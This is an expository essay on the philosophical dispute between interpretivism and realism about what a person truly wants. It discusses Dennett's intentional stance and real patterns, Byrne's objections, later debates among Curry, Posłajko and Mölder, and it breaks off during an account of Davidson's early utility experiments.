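# Interpretivism and realism about what a person truly wants

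## What the dispute is about

In the philosophy of mind, interpretivism and realism are rival accounts of what makes it true that a person wants one thing more than another. Realists hold that there is a fact about what she wants that doesn't depend on how anyone interprets her. Interpretivists hold that to want something just is to be best interpreted as wanting it. Most of the classic texts discuss belief first and then extend their arguments to desire. The dispute has a more practical side for desire, because anyone who tries to serve another person's wishes has to assume that those wishes exist.

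A smoker buys a packet of cigarettes every day but often says, with apparent sincerity, that she wants to quit. A friend who is thinking of hiding the cigarettes would like to know if she really wants to quit, and may never find out. Interpretivists and realists disagree about the prior question of what would make it true that she really wants to quit, or that she really wants to go on smoking.

### Choices, reports and true preferences

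The smoker's choice is what she does at the counter. Her report is what she tells others, or herself, that she wants. Her true preference is what she really wants, and it could agree with either. A desire, by contrast, is a pull towards one thing, and she can feel one pull towards the next cigarette and another towards being rid of the habit. A preference ranks one option above another, so even a complete list of her desires leaves open how she ranks smoking and quitting.

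In *True Believers*, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) called what a person says freely the very best evidence of what she desires, but pointed out that language pushes people into more exact wants than they had before. In his joking example, a customer orders baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Similarly, if a doctor presses the smoker for a date and she names the first of January, she now has an interest in keeping her word, though the date may have been no part of what she wanted when she walked in.

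Her choices seem to be better evidence of what she wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes the usual account, on which one desire is stronger than another if the person is disposed to act on it when she thinks she can satisfy either but not both, all else being equal. By that measure, her desire to smoke seems stronger every day than her desire to quit. But strength might instead be a matter of how much pleasure the outcome would bring, or of how good it seems to her, and by the second of these measures her desire to quit may well be stronger. Another problem with measuring strength by action is that someone who wants a child to do well is less disposed to act on that desire when she is sleepy or low, and it would be odd to conclude that the child's welfare matters less to her then.

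Another proposal is that what a person truly wants depends on what Harry Frankfurt called second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. On this view, the smoker truly wants not to act on her craving. According to the encyclopedia's discussion, however, most second-order desires are means to something else. If she wants to resist the craving only because she wants to stay healthy, she still has two ordinary desires, for cigarettes and for health, and no ranking of them.

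There is a more basic trouble with choices, which is that a single choice never reveals a desire on its own. Suppose a woman leaves home with an umbrella. Carrying it is a nuisance, and we can count that nuisance as a cost of 1. If she leaves it behind, she risks a soaking. Decision theorists value an option by its expected value, which *Supposition and Choice* defines as a probability-weighted average of the ways things might turn out. The probabilities here are the woman's credences, that is, her degrees of belief. Now compare two accounts of her:

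- She hates getting wet (a soaking would cost her 20) and thinks rain unlikely (a credence of 10%). Going without the umbrella has an expected cost of 0.1 × 20 = 2.
- She hardly minds getting wet (a soaking would cost her 2.5) and thinks rain very likely (a credence of 80%). Going without the umbrella has an expected cost of 0.8 × 2.5 = 2.

Since 2 is more than 1, she takes the umbrella on both accounts, although her dislike of rain is eight times as strong on one as on the other. Changing the umbrella's weight does not distinguish the accounts either. If carrying a heavier umbrella had a disutility of 1.5, she would still take it on both accounts, and if it had a disutility of 3, she would leave it at home on both. Her choices about umbrellas on such a morning depend only on the product of the two numbers.

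To test the two accounts against each other, we would have to change her credence, say by showing her a forecast of certain rain. If she believes it completely, the expected loss from going without an umbrella rises to 20 on the first account but only to 2.5 on the second. Carrying the heavy umbrella is a loss of 3, so the first account predicts that she will take it and the second that she won't. But this test works only if we already know how the forecast changed her beliefs. Davidson's radical interpretation, which takes neither beliefs nor desires as given, is an attempt to solve this problem. None of this requires the woman to do any calculations. David Lewis, in a passage that *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021) quotes, took decision theory to systematize platitudes about belief, desire, preference and choice.

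People routinely infer desires from actions. Steglich-Petersen and Michael explain how in *Why Desire Reasoning is Developmentally Prior to Belief Reasoning*. Bob sees Sally open a cookie jar and concludes that she wants a cookie. He believes that there are cookies in the jar, and he uses his own belief in place of hers. This shortcut fails if Sally disagrees with him about what is in the jar. With the smoker, it is risky from the start. She might make her daily purchase because she would rather smoke than be healthy. She might also much prefer to quit, but be convinced that she would not last until the evening and see no point in a miserable afternoon.

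### Having a virus and having style

Dennett opened his essay with two views of what it is to have a belief. On the first, whether a person has a certain belief is an internal matter of fact, like whether she has caught a certain virus, and an observer can often make a very good guess about it. On the second, it is like whether she has style or talent, and people tend to answer that sort of question by saying that it depends on what you are interested in.

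Both pictures can be applied to wanting. If wanting to quit is like having a virus, then the smoker's purchases and promises are symptoms. Her friends can guess from them, but some state of her body makes the guess right or wrong, and a good enough test could prove all her friends wrong. Style is a matter of how a person dresses, talks and carries herself, taken together, so no blood test could detect it, and two sensible judges may differ about it. If wanting to quit is like style, then whether she wants to quit depends on how her purchases, promises and abandoned attempts fit together. Perhaps it also depends on who is asking, since her tobacconist needs to know how many packets to order and her doctor needs to know whether a prescription is worth writing.

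Dennett added that neither picture, put so baldly, is fair to any serious theorist, and the second must be made more precise before it becomes interpretivism. Byrne's *Interpretivism* gives a more precise version, although Byrne goes on to reject the view. He imagines an Ideal Interpreter, an idealised human being who works out what other people believe and desire. Interpretivism about belief is then the thesis that a person believes something if and only if a suitably informed Ideal Interpreter would be disposed to attribute that belief to her, and that we can know this equivalence without empirical research. The interpreter must not start out knowing the person's beliefs and desires, or the thesis would be trivial. Extended to preferences, the thesis is that a person's wants are the ones she has according to the best interpretation of her.

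Appealing to an Ideal Interpreter means that what a person truly wants no longer depends on who is asking. An actual observer who disagrees with the Ideal Interpreter is mistaken, so both the smoker and her mother can be wrong about what the smoker truly wants.

Realism is the view that a person's preferences are facts about her which do not depend on how anyone, even an ideal interpreter, would interpret them. A realist may well agree that a careful interpreter would usually be right about what the smoker wants. The two sides disagree about whether the best interpretation, made by the best rules and with all the relevant information, could still be wrong about what a person wants. The realist has to allow that it could, while the interpretivist holds that there is no further fact for it to get wrong. Dennett calls himself a mild realist because he thinks it is an objective matter how well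 a person's behaviour can be predicted by treating her as a rational agent, which he calls the intentional stance. He is still an interpretivist by the definition above, since that objective fact is about how well an interpretation works.

Analytical behaviourism and eliminativism are easy to confuse with interpretivism and realism. Analytical behaviourism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, identifies a mental state with a disposition or family of dispositions to behave. It differs from realism as most realists hold it because it posits no inner state behind the behaviour, and from interpretivism because it doesn't appeal to an interpreter. Eliminativists think that there are no beliefs or desires, so they reject both the realist's facts about what a person wants and the interpreter's verdicts.

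A long-standing problem for behaviourism, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), is that nobody can list the behaviour that goes with believing it will rain without mentioning what the person wants. For example, people who believe it will rain but enjoy getting wet leave their umbrellas at home.

### Two ways for a question to stay open

When we cannot tell what the smoker wants, the trouble may lie in our evidence or in the facts themselves.

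Underdetermination means that the available evidence fits several answers, though one of them may still be correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. She cannot have bought six oranges, which would cost $12, but she could have bought one, two, three or four and spent the rest on apples. Only one of these combinations is what she actually bought, and looking in her bag would show which.

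Indeterminacy means that several answers fit all the facts, so none is uniquely correct. The idea owes most to the philosopher W. V. Quine, who applied it to translation. His thesis about meanings, as *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy* puts it, is that "there isn't anything there to be found", not that they are hard to discover. Dennett gives the more everyday example of an audio amplifier that has partly melted. Someone trying to draw its wiring diagram could know where every drop of solder ended up and still have two diagrams that fit the lump about equally well. Further inspection would not help, because the lump no longer has a single wiring.

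If a friend knows only what the smoker buys, that evidence at least underdetermines what the smoker truly wants. Her diary might settle the question. But if everything about her, including the state of every neuron, fitted both answers equally well, what she wants would be indeterminate, and the friend would have nothing further to learn. Dennett suspects that this happens in some ordinary cases. When people seem to be deceiving themselves, he thinks, there may be no fact of the matter about exactly what they believe and desire. Stronger realists reply that these people do have particular beliefs and desires, which the interpreter has failed to identify.

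Which of the two conditions we are in depends on the admitted facts, the facts an interpretation has to fit. These might be the person's behaviour alone, her behaviour and dispositions, or every physical fact, including those about her brain. An example from Byrne shows why the choice matters. A walker glimpses a rabbit in long grass, gives no sign of it, and has forgotten it by the end of the walk. Nothing he ever does distinguishes him from a walker who missed the rabbit. Yet he did believe it was there, and would have said so if he had met a rabbit hunter a moment later. The same could happen to the smoker if she firmly resolves on the bus to quit and something distracts her before she has told anyone. What she would have said if asked may settle whether she made the resolution, even though her actual behaviour does not.

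### Three separate questions

A view can answer three questions about a person's preferences independently: whether they depend on an interpreter, whether they are determinate, so that there is always a fact about how she ranks two options, and whether they are located in her head. The virus picture suggests that preferences are determinate, located in her head and independent of any interpreter. The style picture suggests the reverse on all three. These pictures feel like the only two options because each answers all three questions together.

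Interpretivism is compatible with fully determinate preferences, although Dennett and Davidson both accept that some attributions of belief are indeterminate. Byrne sets indeterminacy aside for simplicity when he states the view, and his definition does not depend on it. If the rules of interpretation always selected a single interpretation, preferences would be perfectly determinate on the interpretivist view. A realist, in turn, can allow gaps in what a person wants. She might hold that a smoker has two powerful desires and has never ranked them, and that this is a fact about the smoker which no interpretation could change.

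Interpretivism need not be a theory about behaviour alone. Dennett and Davidson think that an interpreter doesn't need to look inside anyone's head, but Byrne points out that an interpretivist can also take inner facts into account. He borrows a case from Christopher Peacocke, in which a body behaves exactly as a person would but is a hollow shell controlled remotely from Mars. If we think that this body has no beliefs or desires, we can tell the Ideal Interpreter what is inside it.

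Realists need not hold that what a person wants depends only on what is inside her head. Some, including Ruth Millikan, take a desire to be a state with the biological function of producing certain actions, and a state's function can depend on how it evolved or on what the creature has learned. Two people whose inner states now work in exactly the same way could then differ in what those states are for, whether or not anyone interprets them. A person's surroundings matter as well. Dennett uses Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth, a planet that duplicates ours down to the smallest details. If the smoker wants to quit for her daughter's sake, her double on Twin Earth wants to quit for the sake of a different child, however alike their brains may be.

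Brain science bears on the location question. Dennett observes that on the virus picture, physiology could in principle "trump" every method that studies a person from the outside. If we found the right state in the smoker's brain, what she buys or says would no longer matter. The other picture naturally suggests the opposite. If wanting to quit is more like having style, a scanner would seem to have nothing to find, and a complete record of the smoker's brain would leave her friend exactly as unsure as before. The general claim is that if interpretivism is true, no amount of brain data could remove the uncertainty about what a person truly wants.

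## Dennett: wanting as a pattern that prediction picks out

Dennett built his account of wanting on a method for predicting behaviour. A cook who predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner from its physical make-up and the laws of nature takes what Dennett calls the physical stance. Someone who sets an alarm clock takes the design stance. She may not know whether the clock runs on a spring or a battery, but she assumes it will work as designed. Neither stance helps much in predicting whether a colleague will come to lunch, so people use the intentional stance for that.

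### The intentional strategy

Dennett sets out the strategy as a series of steps:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what desires it ought to have, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

The rule for beliefs is to attribute to the agent all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. For example, few people would believe a man who watched someone load a gun and then said he didn't know it was loaded. The rule attributes slightly too many beliefs, since everyone forgets things, and it attributes no false ones. Dennett thinks a false belief needs a special history, which usually starts from true beliefs, as when a friend misleads someone who has good reason to trust him.

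The fundamental rule for desires is likewise to attribute those the agent ought to have. For human beings, the basic ones are desires for survival, absence of pain, food, comfort, procreation and entertainment. Nobody needs a further reason for wanting these things. Two derived rules add desires for whatever the agent believes is good for it and whatever it believes is the best means to something else it wants. Bizarre or harmful desires, like false beliefs, need a special explanation.

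By these rules, an interpreter attributes both desires to the smoker. She wants to live and believes that smoking will shorten her life, so she wants to quit as a means to living longer. Because cigarettes are harmful, her desire for them needs a special explanation, and nicotine addiction is a familiar one. The rules do not rank the two desires, so to find her preference, the interpreter has to ask which ranking best predicts what she does.

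Dennett trusts the rules because he thinks evolution has designed human beings to believe what they ought to believe and want what they ought to want. He admits that this is uninformative, because it leaves out how the machinery works. The interpreter starts by assuming that the person is perfectly rational, then revises downwards as circumstances require. In *True Believers*, Dennett says little about how far to revise and sets aside the interpretation of irrational people. This gap matters for the smoker, because an interpreter who assumes a little more weakness of will can attribute a stronger wish to quit on the same evidence.

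Speech complicates the rule for desires. A diner can ask for a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and butter, and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy, and no observer could have attributed so specific a desire to her if she had kept quiet. But language also forces people to declare desires more exact than any they had, as when someone who orders baked beans is asked how many. Dennett warns that a theorist who notices how exact these declarations are, but overlooks that language forced people to be so exact, will easily conclude that desires are like sentences stored in the head, which is roughly what Jerry Fodor believes.

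### Lecterns and true believers

The strategy works on a surprising range of things. A chess computer won't take a knight if it "knows" that it would then lose a rook. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best path, and this was a useful guide to protecting a water pump. Most people would say that lightning has no desires and that the electrician was speaking loosely.

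Dennett, who does not try to separate real desires from useful pretence, holds that all there is to being a true believer is being a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy reliably predicts. To hold a particular belief is to be such a system whose best (most predictive) interpretation includes that belief. Dennett himself calls this claim about belief perverse. The matching claim about desire is that the smoker wants to quit if and only if her most predictive interpretation includes a desire to quit.

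One worry is that the criterion would count everything as having beliefs and desires. Dennett imagines that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would keep still, as the lectern does. Dennett answers that we learn nothing from this interpretation, because we already knew the lectern would keep still and chose the belief and desire to match. With people, animals and chess computers, the same strategy lets us make predictions that we could not practically make any other way.

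The strategy's predictions are often unspecific, but they still rule out many possible actions. A chess player may have dozens of legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen with any merit, and an observer who treats her as wanting to win can discard the rest. The observer may not know what a stock trader will buy this afternoon, but can still be confident that the trader won't buy utilities.

This answer to the lectern raises another worry. If the difference between a person and a lectern is that we need the strategy for people, then the difference seems to depend on our own ignorance. An engineer who understands how a thermostat works doesn't need to talk about what it wants. Likewise, a sufficiently clever physicist wouldn't need to talk about what the smoker wants. It would be strange if the smoker had desires from her friend's point of view but none from the physicist's.

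### The Martians and the stockbroker

Dennett takes up a case that Robert Nozick put to him. Martians far more intelligent than humans arrive on Earth, and we are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They can predict everything we do from physics alone. They can even predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones index several days ahead, though they see only particles and no brokers or bids.

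Suppose the Martians watch a stockbroker telephone an order for 500 General Motors shares. They can calculate how each finger will move on the dial and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But he could have dialled with a different finger or phrased the order differently, and the effect on the market would have been the same. There are indefinitely many ways of ordering 500 shares, and a physical description doesn't show what they have in common. Dennett concludes that Martians who didn't notice this pattern would be missing something perfectly objective. People can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but how well it works is not up to them.

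He also imagines a Martian and an Earthling competing to predict what will happen after Mrs Gardner answers the telephone in her kitchen. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle of something alcoholic. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating a vast number of interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away. The Earthling's success would look like magic to a Martian who had no notion of beliefs and desires.

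Dennett notices a flaw in this story. A Martian who makes a bet with an Earthling already treats her as someone with beliefs and a wish to win, so he would almost certainly see the same pattern in other people. Dennett thinks the flaw supports his view, because it suggests that no intelligent being could avoid taking the intentional stance towards itself and the beings it communicates with.

The case is a good reply to the charge that desires exist only in the mind of the observer. But it doesn't show that each person has only one such pattern, which must be true for there to be one answer to what the smoker truly wants.

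### When a pattern is real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gave a test for whether a pattern is really there. He printed six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. A program filled every row with alternating runs of ten black and ten white dots, starting with black, to make five black bars. It then flipped some of the dots at random, in proportions that varied between pictures. In one picture the bars are almost perfect, and in another nobody could tell there had been any.

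Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the bars are nearly perfect, the sender can use a much shorter message that describes the bars and then lists the dots that don't fit. The list grows with the noise, and for the noisiest picture the message is no shorter than the dot-by-dot version. Dennett borrowed the idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if no description of it is shorter than the series. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the data, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

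The last clause means that a pattern can exist whether or not anyone can see it. The bars are obvious to human eyes, but the same dots would look random if someone converted them into a string of hexadecimal digits. A creature with different senses might see patterns that humans never notice.

Dennett connects his example of dot patterns to desires through the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. The game uses a grid of cells, each either on or off, and a single rule determines each cell's next state from the present states of the cell and its eight neighbours. Nothing about the grid is hidden, and anyone who applies the rule can predict its whole future without error. In principle, someone could build a computer out of these cells and have it play chess against itself. An observer who realised what the cells were doing could predict how they would change by looking for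 white's best move, instead of calculating the states of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. The prediction could be wrong, because the program may play badly, but this method saves an enormous amount of calculation.

People who make predictions can balance risk against effort in more than one way. Dennett describes two men, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next item in a noisy series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects a good many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so his pattern is more complicated and he is wrong only about 5% of the time. Brown thinks his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because his quick calculations let him place more bets. Both patterns pass the test, since each man profits by betting on his.

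### One hundred evenings

A small example with invented numbers shows how two interpretations of one person can tie. Someone records whether a woman called Ella goes out on each of 100 evenings. Jones thinks she cares more about company than work, and his rule is that she goes out if and only if a friend has invited her. Brown thinks she cares more about finishing her work than about company, and his rule is that she goes out if and only if she has finished it. Everyone involved knows which evenings she had an invitation and which evenings she had finished her work. Suppose each rule takes 20 bits to state and is wrong on 12 evenings, and the two rules are never wrong on the same evening.

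The raw record takes 100 bits, one for each evening. To send it using Jones's rule, we state the rule, which takes 20 bits, and then list the 12 evenings that are exceptions. There are about 10<sup>15</sup>, or roughly 2<sup>50</sup>, ways to choose 12 evenings out of 100, so identifying the right 12 takes about 50 bits. The whole message therefore takes 20 + 50 = 70 bits. Brown's message is exactly as long. Both men have found a real pattern, and the test gives no basis for choosing between them.

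Brown and Jones are never wrong on the same evening, so they disagree on 24 evenings, and each is right on 12 of those. They agree on the other 76, and both are right. If there is no further regularity in who wins, neither man can use his losses to improve his rule, and a longer series of bets will keep giving them the same score.

But we could write a shorter message than either of theirs by stating both rules and then listing the 12 of the 24 disputed evenings on which Jones was right. The rules take 40 bits and the list about 21, for a total of about 61. On the disputed evenings this message only records what Ella did, so it doesn't show that either Jones or Brown was right. Those were the evenings when she had an invitation but also had work to do, or had finished her work but had no invitation. An interpreter might conclude that she wants both things and has no settled preference between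 them. Dennett doesn't discuss this possibility, but it suggests that when two rankings fit equally well, the best interpretation may leave the ranking out.

### Brown's Ella and Jones's Ella

Dennett's own example of Ella is starker. Brown and Jones interpret her in ways that agree in outline but not at every point. Brown predicts that she will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. If Brown turns out to be right, Dennett denies that this shows Brown's interpretation was better. Brown has made other mistakes, such as about whether Ella would order steak or lobster, and attributed them to noise. Jones can attribute this mistake to noise too, and Dennett thinks that would be no more ad hoc.

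Dennett grants that a closer look at Ella in the last seconds before her death would have favoured Brown, and that enough detail might have revealed what was coming even earlier. But to collect that detail, he says, an observer has to drop the intentional stance and study Ella's design or physical state. Brown and Jones had both agreed to ignore such detail for the sake of predictions they could actually make. Dennett concludes that two systems of attribution could differ substantially, even in what they predict, without any deeper fact making one of them the description of what Ella really believes and wants. An observer would be free to choose between them on practical grounds.

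Dennett thinks that some interpretations are wrong. An interpreter who has to explain that Ella mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, because of a fantasy that she had for some further reason, has lost the argument. But Dennett's indeterminacy is more serious than Davidson's, because his rival interpretations can predict different behavior. Davidson compares rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, and no one can win a bet by using one scale instead of the other.

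The example is hard to accept, partly because a wrong guess about lobster and a wrong guess about suicide count as one error each. Dennett says that the choice between patterns may depend on how dangerous errors are, so anyone who cares about Ella has a strong reason to prefer Brown's interpretation. On Dennett's view, though, that reason comes from what the person cares about, not from a further fact about what Ella wants. A realist will object to an earlier step, where Dennett treats the details of Ella's last hours as noise, since much of the indeterminacy depends on it. If those details are facts about Ella, an interpretation ought to fit them, whatever stance it takes to discover them.

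### How often rival interpretations would arise

In *True Believers* Dennett had called the threat of radically different but equally good interpretations "practically negligible" for human beings. He contrasts us with a thermostat, which we can credit with about half a dozen beliefs. If we connect the same device to a water tank or a train, it will regulate the water level or the train's speed instead, so there is little reason to say that its beliefs are about heat. Suppose we give it eyes that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying its own fuel. The more we add, the fewer other tasks the device could do without changes to its inner organisation, and the fewer interpretations fit it. Human beings are so intricately connected to their surroundings that almost no other surroundings could be substituted.

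Dennett borrows a comparison with code-breaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who observed that the longer a coded text is, the less likely it is to have two unrelated solutions. Ella's evenings give a rough idea of how large this effect is. With 20 bits we can write about a million rules. A rule that had nothing to do with Ella would be right about half the time. Over 10 evenings, roughly one such rule in a hundred would be wrong no more than once, so about 11,000 of the million would seem to predict her evenings well. Over 100 evenings, the chance that even one of the million would be wrong no more than 12 times is about one in a billion.

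These figures count against unrelated interpretations, but not against the two in the example, which agree on 76 evenings out of 100 because each is partly right about Ella. The disputes that matter in practice are usually between interpretations that overlap in this way. The smoker's mother and her tobacconist agree about where she lives, whom she loves and what she thinks cigarettes cost, but disagree about whether she would rather quit. Dennett may well be right that wholesale rivals are negligible, even though narrow disagreements over one important preference are common. By 1991 he was calling radical indeterminacy a genuine and stable possibility, with Ella as his example.

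### Byrne's objections

Byrne thinks the whole approach is mistaken. He objects to the formula that ties a person's beliefs to the verdicts of an Ideal Interpreter. He takes Dennett's interpreter to be what he calls a Homely Interpreter, who uses ordinary people's methods but never misapplies them, never gets tired, and can watch her subject on film from every angle.

Byrne first imagines a believer who gives off rays that confuse any interpreter who comes near, so that she misses many of his beliefs or gets them wrong. Asking what she would say if he gave off no rays doesn't help, because his beliefs might cause the rays, in which case he would believe different things without them. Byrne also describes someone with astonishing powers of perception who believes, on excellent evidence, that nobody is observing him. He would detect any interpreter, however careful, and would then lose that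 belief, so no Homely Interpreter could discover it.

These cases are far-fetched, but the case of the walker who glimpses a rabbit and forgets it is realistic. An interpreter who knows only his actual behaviour cannot detect his belief. Looking inside his head would not necessarily help her. Even if a light marked "rabbit" came on in his brain, we would need empirical research to know that the light went with the belief, and Byrne's interpretivist says that we can know the link between interpretation and belief without such research. We could tell the interpreter what the walker would have done if he had met a rabbit hunter, but then we would also have to tell her what he would have done in countless other situations, and no ordinary interpreter has ever known all that. In Byrne's view, this removes whatever support interpretivism drew from the way people actually interpret one another.

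He considers a more modest version, in which the interpreter may miss some beliefs but is always right about those she attributes. A man says there is a cup on the table and reaches for it when the tea is ready. Any interpreter would say he believes there is a cup there, but he may think somebody is tricking him with an illusion and be pretending to fall for it. To rule this out, the interpreter again needs to know what he would have done in other circumstances. The same problem arises for the smoker, who might tell everyone she wants to quit just to stop them nagging.

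Language is a problem for the Homely Interpreter in particular, because she has to understand what people say, and ordinary methods of interpretation don't guarantee that she could learn Chinese. If we simply give her the language, we also give her many facts about what its speakers believe.

Byrne also points out that the interpreter has beliefs of her own. An account of belief that mentions an interpreter's judgements already assumes there are facts about what interpreters believe, so it can't explain what such facts consist in. An account of wanting alone would avoid this circularity, since the judgement that Ella wants company is a belief and not a desire. Dennett can't give such an account, because his strategy attributes beliefs and desires together, and each helps to determine the other.

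### Keeping the pattern without the interpreter

A defender of Dennett can reply that only the pattern matters and that talk of an interpreter is only a way of describing it. On this reading, an interpretation is a description that predicts behaviour well, and it can exist even if nobody has thought of it. *Real Patterns* supports this reading, because Dennett says there that a pattern is real even if nobody can find the short description of it.

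Several of Byrne's objections then lose their force. Rays that confuse people do not change which description of the believer is shortest. The best interpretation of someone can include his belief that nobody is watching him, provided that nobody actually has to be there to make the interpretation. And without an interpreter, the account does not explain beliefs by appealing to an interpreter's beliefs, so it is not circular in that way.

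The rabbit is a harder case, and the result depends on which facts count as data. If the data are only what the walker did, a description that mentions the rabbit is longer than one that leaves it out, and predicts no better. But Dennett also counts dispositions. In *Real Patterns* he says that when we talk of beliefs we indirectly measure something spread through "the behavioral dispositions of the brain (and body)". The walker was disposed to tell a hunter about the rabbit, so a good description of his dispositions will include the sighting. This makes the compression test much less definite. A picture has 900 dots, but nobody can say how many things the walker would have done in how many situations, or how much weight each should have.

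Byrne could accept much of this. He says that none of his objections count against the view that a person's mental states depend on her dispositions to behave, and he doesn't call a theory "interpretivism" if it could do without its interpreter. Dennett's view is still interpretivist on the broader definition, by which a person wants whatever the best interpretation attributes to her. But when two patterns tie, as they do for Ella, Dennett leaves the choice to the observer, so his view needs an interpreter to choose between the patterns, though not to make them real.

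### One interpreter or many

Some recent interpretivists still appeal to an interpreter but no longer require an ideal one. Krzysztof Posłajko had turned Byrne's doubts into a dilemma. If an ideal interpreter decides what people believe, the theory no longer reflects how people actually attribute beliefs. If ordinary interpreters decide, they can never be wrong. Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, answers that ordinary interpreters can decide and still make mistakes. Each interpreter has a model of what it is to have a certain attitude, and these models may vary between interpreters. An interpreter makes a mistake when she misjudges how well somebody fits her own model.

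Suppose the smoker's doctor thinks she really wants to quit if she would accept a prescription he offered, while her mother thinks she does if she regrets every cigarette. If she would throw the prescription away but does regret every cigarette, then it is false by the doctor's model that she wants to quit and true by her mother's. Either of them could still be wrong, as the doctor would be if he expected her to take the tablets.

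Curry can therefore explain mistakes about how well a person fits a model, but he has no obvious way to say that someone is using the wrong model. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, had already argued that many different standards govern how people attribute beliefs. An interpretivist must then either deny that such standards are part of what belief is, or accept a list of standards that changes with the context. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to do what the smoker truly wants, because the smoker will have as many true preferences about quitting as there are models in use around her.

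Curry combines interpretivism with dispositionalism, the theory that to have a belief is to have certain dispositions. Posłajko objected that dispositionalism does better without interpreters. Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, replies that a dispositionalist has to say which dispositions together make up one belief. The smoker is disposed to sigh when she opens a packet, to read articles about lungs and to avoid her doctor, and the list alone doesn't show whether these dispositions belong to one attitude or three. Curry thinks that interpreters' models group them. A dispositionalist who rejects those models must look for some deeper principle, such as the functional organisation inside the head, and would no longer have a theory about dispositions alone.

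Posłajko has since set out his own view, which he calls minimal non-realism, in the book *Unreal Beliefs*. He holds that beliefs exist, because people meet the ordinary conditions for applying the word. But he holds that they aren't real, because there is no objective similarity between people who share a belief and because beliefs cause nothing. Curry argues in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)* that if beliefs are socially constructed, the grounds for saying they exist are also grounds for calling them real, even by Posłajko's definition. Posłajko stands by his position in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism* and criticises the idea that beliefs are a socially constructed natural kind.

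His exchange with the Estonian philosopher Bruno Mölder returns to whether anyone needs an interpreter. In Mölder's theory, people have the mental states that are canonically ascribable to them. An ascription is canonical if it coherently combines the different sources of evidence and would not need revision if someone actually made it. The sources include the person's behaviour, what is affecting her, her background and her other mental states. Mölder holds, in *Mind Re-ascribed*, that this standard should not be explained in terms of an ideal interpreter. Ordinary people can meet it but can also fall short of it, so he avoids both sides of the dilemma.

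Posłajko objects that nothing in this theory really depends on interpretation. He compares beliefs with boulders. A boulder is any rock more than 25.6 cm across. That threshold hardly marks a deep division in nature, but nobody thinks that rocks become boulders because people classify them. Likewise, if there are beliefs whenever the conditions for the word "belief" are met, their existence would not seem to depend on anyone's interpretation. He also asks how a person's having a belief could consist in a merely possible interpretation, one that nobody has made.

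Mölder (2026), in *Belief: Minimal Non-Realism and the Constitutive Role of Interpretation*, answers that the conditions for applying the two words differ in kind. Once we have settled what counts as a boulder, we can identify one with a tape measure. To find out what someone believes, an interpreter has to fit the evidence together in a new way each time. Mölder thinks the interpreter can't be eliminated because nobody could write this skill out as a set of rules. He also says that the interpretation need only be possible, because having a belief is just being correctly describable as having it.

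If Mölder is right about the skill, it is harder to keep Dennett's pattern and drop the interpreter. The compression test requires only that a description exist that would do the interpreter's job, even if nobody ever finds it. Mölder makes a good case that no one could write such a description down, but to defeat the test he would have to show that none exists. He also allows a range of acceptable ascriptions, not just the one an ideal interpreter would make. Two competent people could weigh the smoker's purchases against her promises, reach different rankings, and both stay within that range.

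## Davidson: measuring belief and desire together

A single choice reflects both what a person believes and what she wants, as the umbrella example showed. The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that the meaning of her words was a third unknown. We learn most of what people believe and want by listening to them, but we can't understand what they say unless we already know a good deal about what they believe and want. Davidson tried to show how an interpreter could work out all three together. He modeled his approach on decision theory, which he got to know early in his career by running experiments on gambling.

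### Bets for small change

Davidson arrived at Stanford University in January 1951, having written his dissertation on Plato. Within about three years, he and his colleague Patrick Suppes were discussing how to measure utility by experiment. Neither had run an experiment before, as Suppes (2006) recalled in *Memories of Donald Davidson*, so they recruited Sidney Siegel, a graduate student in psychology.

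In *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (1955), Davidson, Siegel and Suppes wanted to improve on the work of Mosteller and Nogee, who had offered bets to nine Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard. A player could refuse a bet, or accept it and either lose 5 cents or win a stated sum. If he accepted a bet about half the time, Mosteller and Nogee took him to be indifferent between accepting and refusing, and calculated the utility of the prize from the odds. Davidson and his colleagues objected that this calculation assumes that the player's credence equals the official odds. A player who refuses a good bet might care a great deal about 5 cents, or he might distrust the odds. One could just as well assume that people value money in proportion to its amount, and use the same choices to calculate their credences. Also, one option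 was nearly always to sit out, so any liking or distaste for gambling would distort the results.

In their own experiments, finished in the first half of 1954, subjects mostly chose between two bets on the same event. For example, one bet might win 5 cents on heads and lose 10 on tails, while the other might win 16 and lose 22. The experimenters assigned a utility of −1 to losing 4 cents and +1 to winning 6 cents, then looked for the sums with utilities of −5, −3, 3 and 5. Suppose a subject thinks heads and tails equally likely, and is indifferent between losing 4 cents for certain and a toss that either wins 6 cents or loses 11. The toss must then have an average utility of −1. Since winning 6 cents has a utility of +1, losing 11 cents must have a utility of −3.

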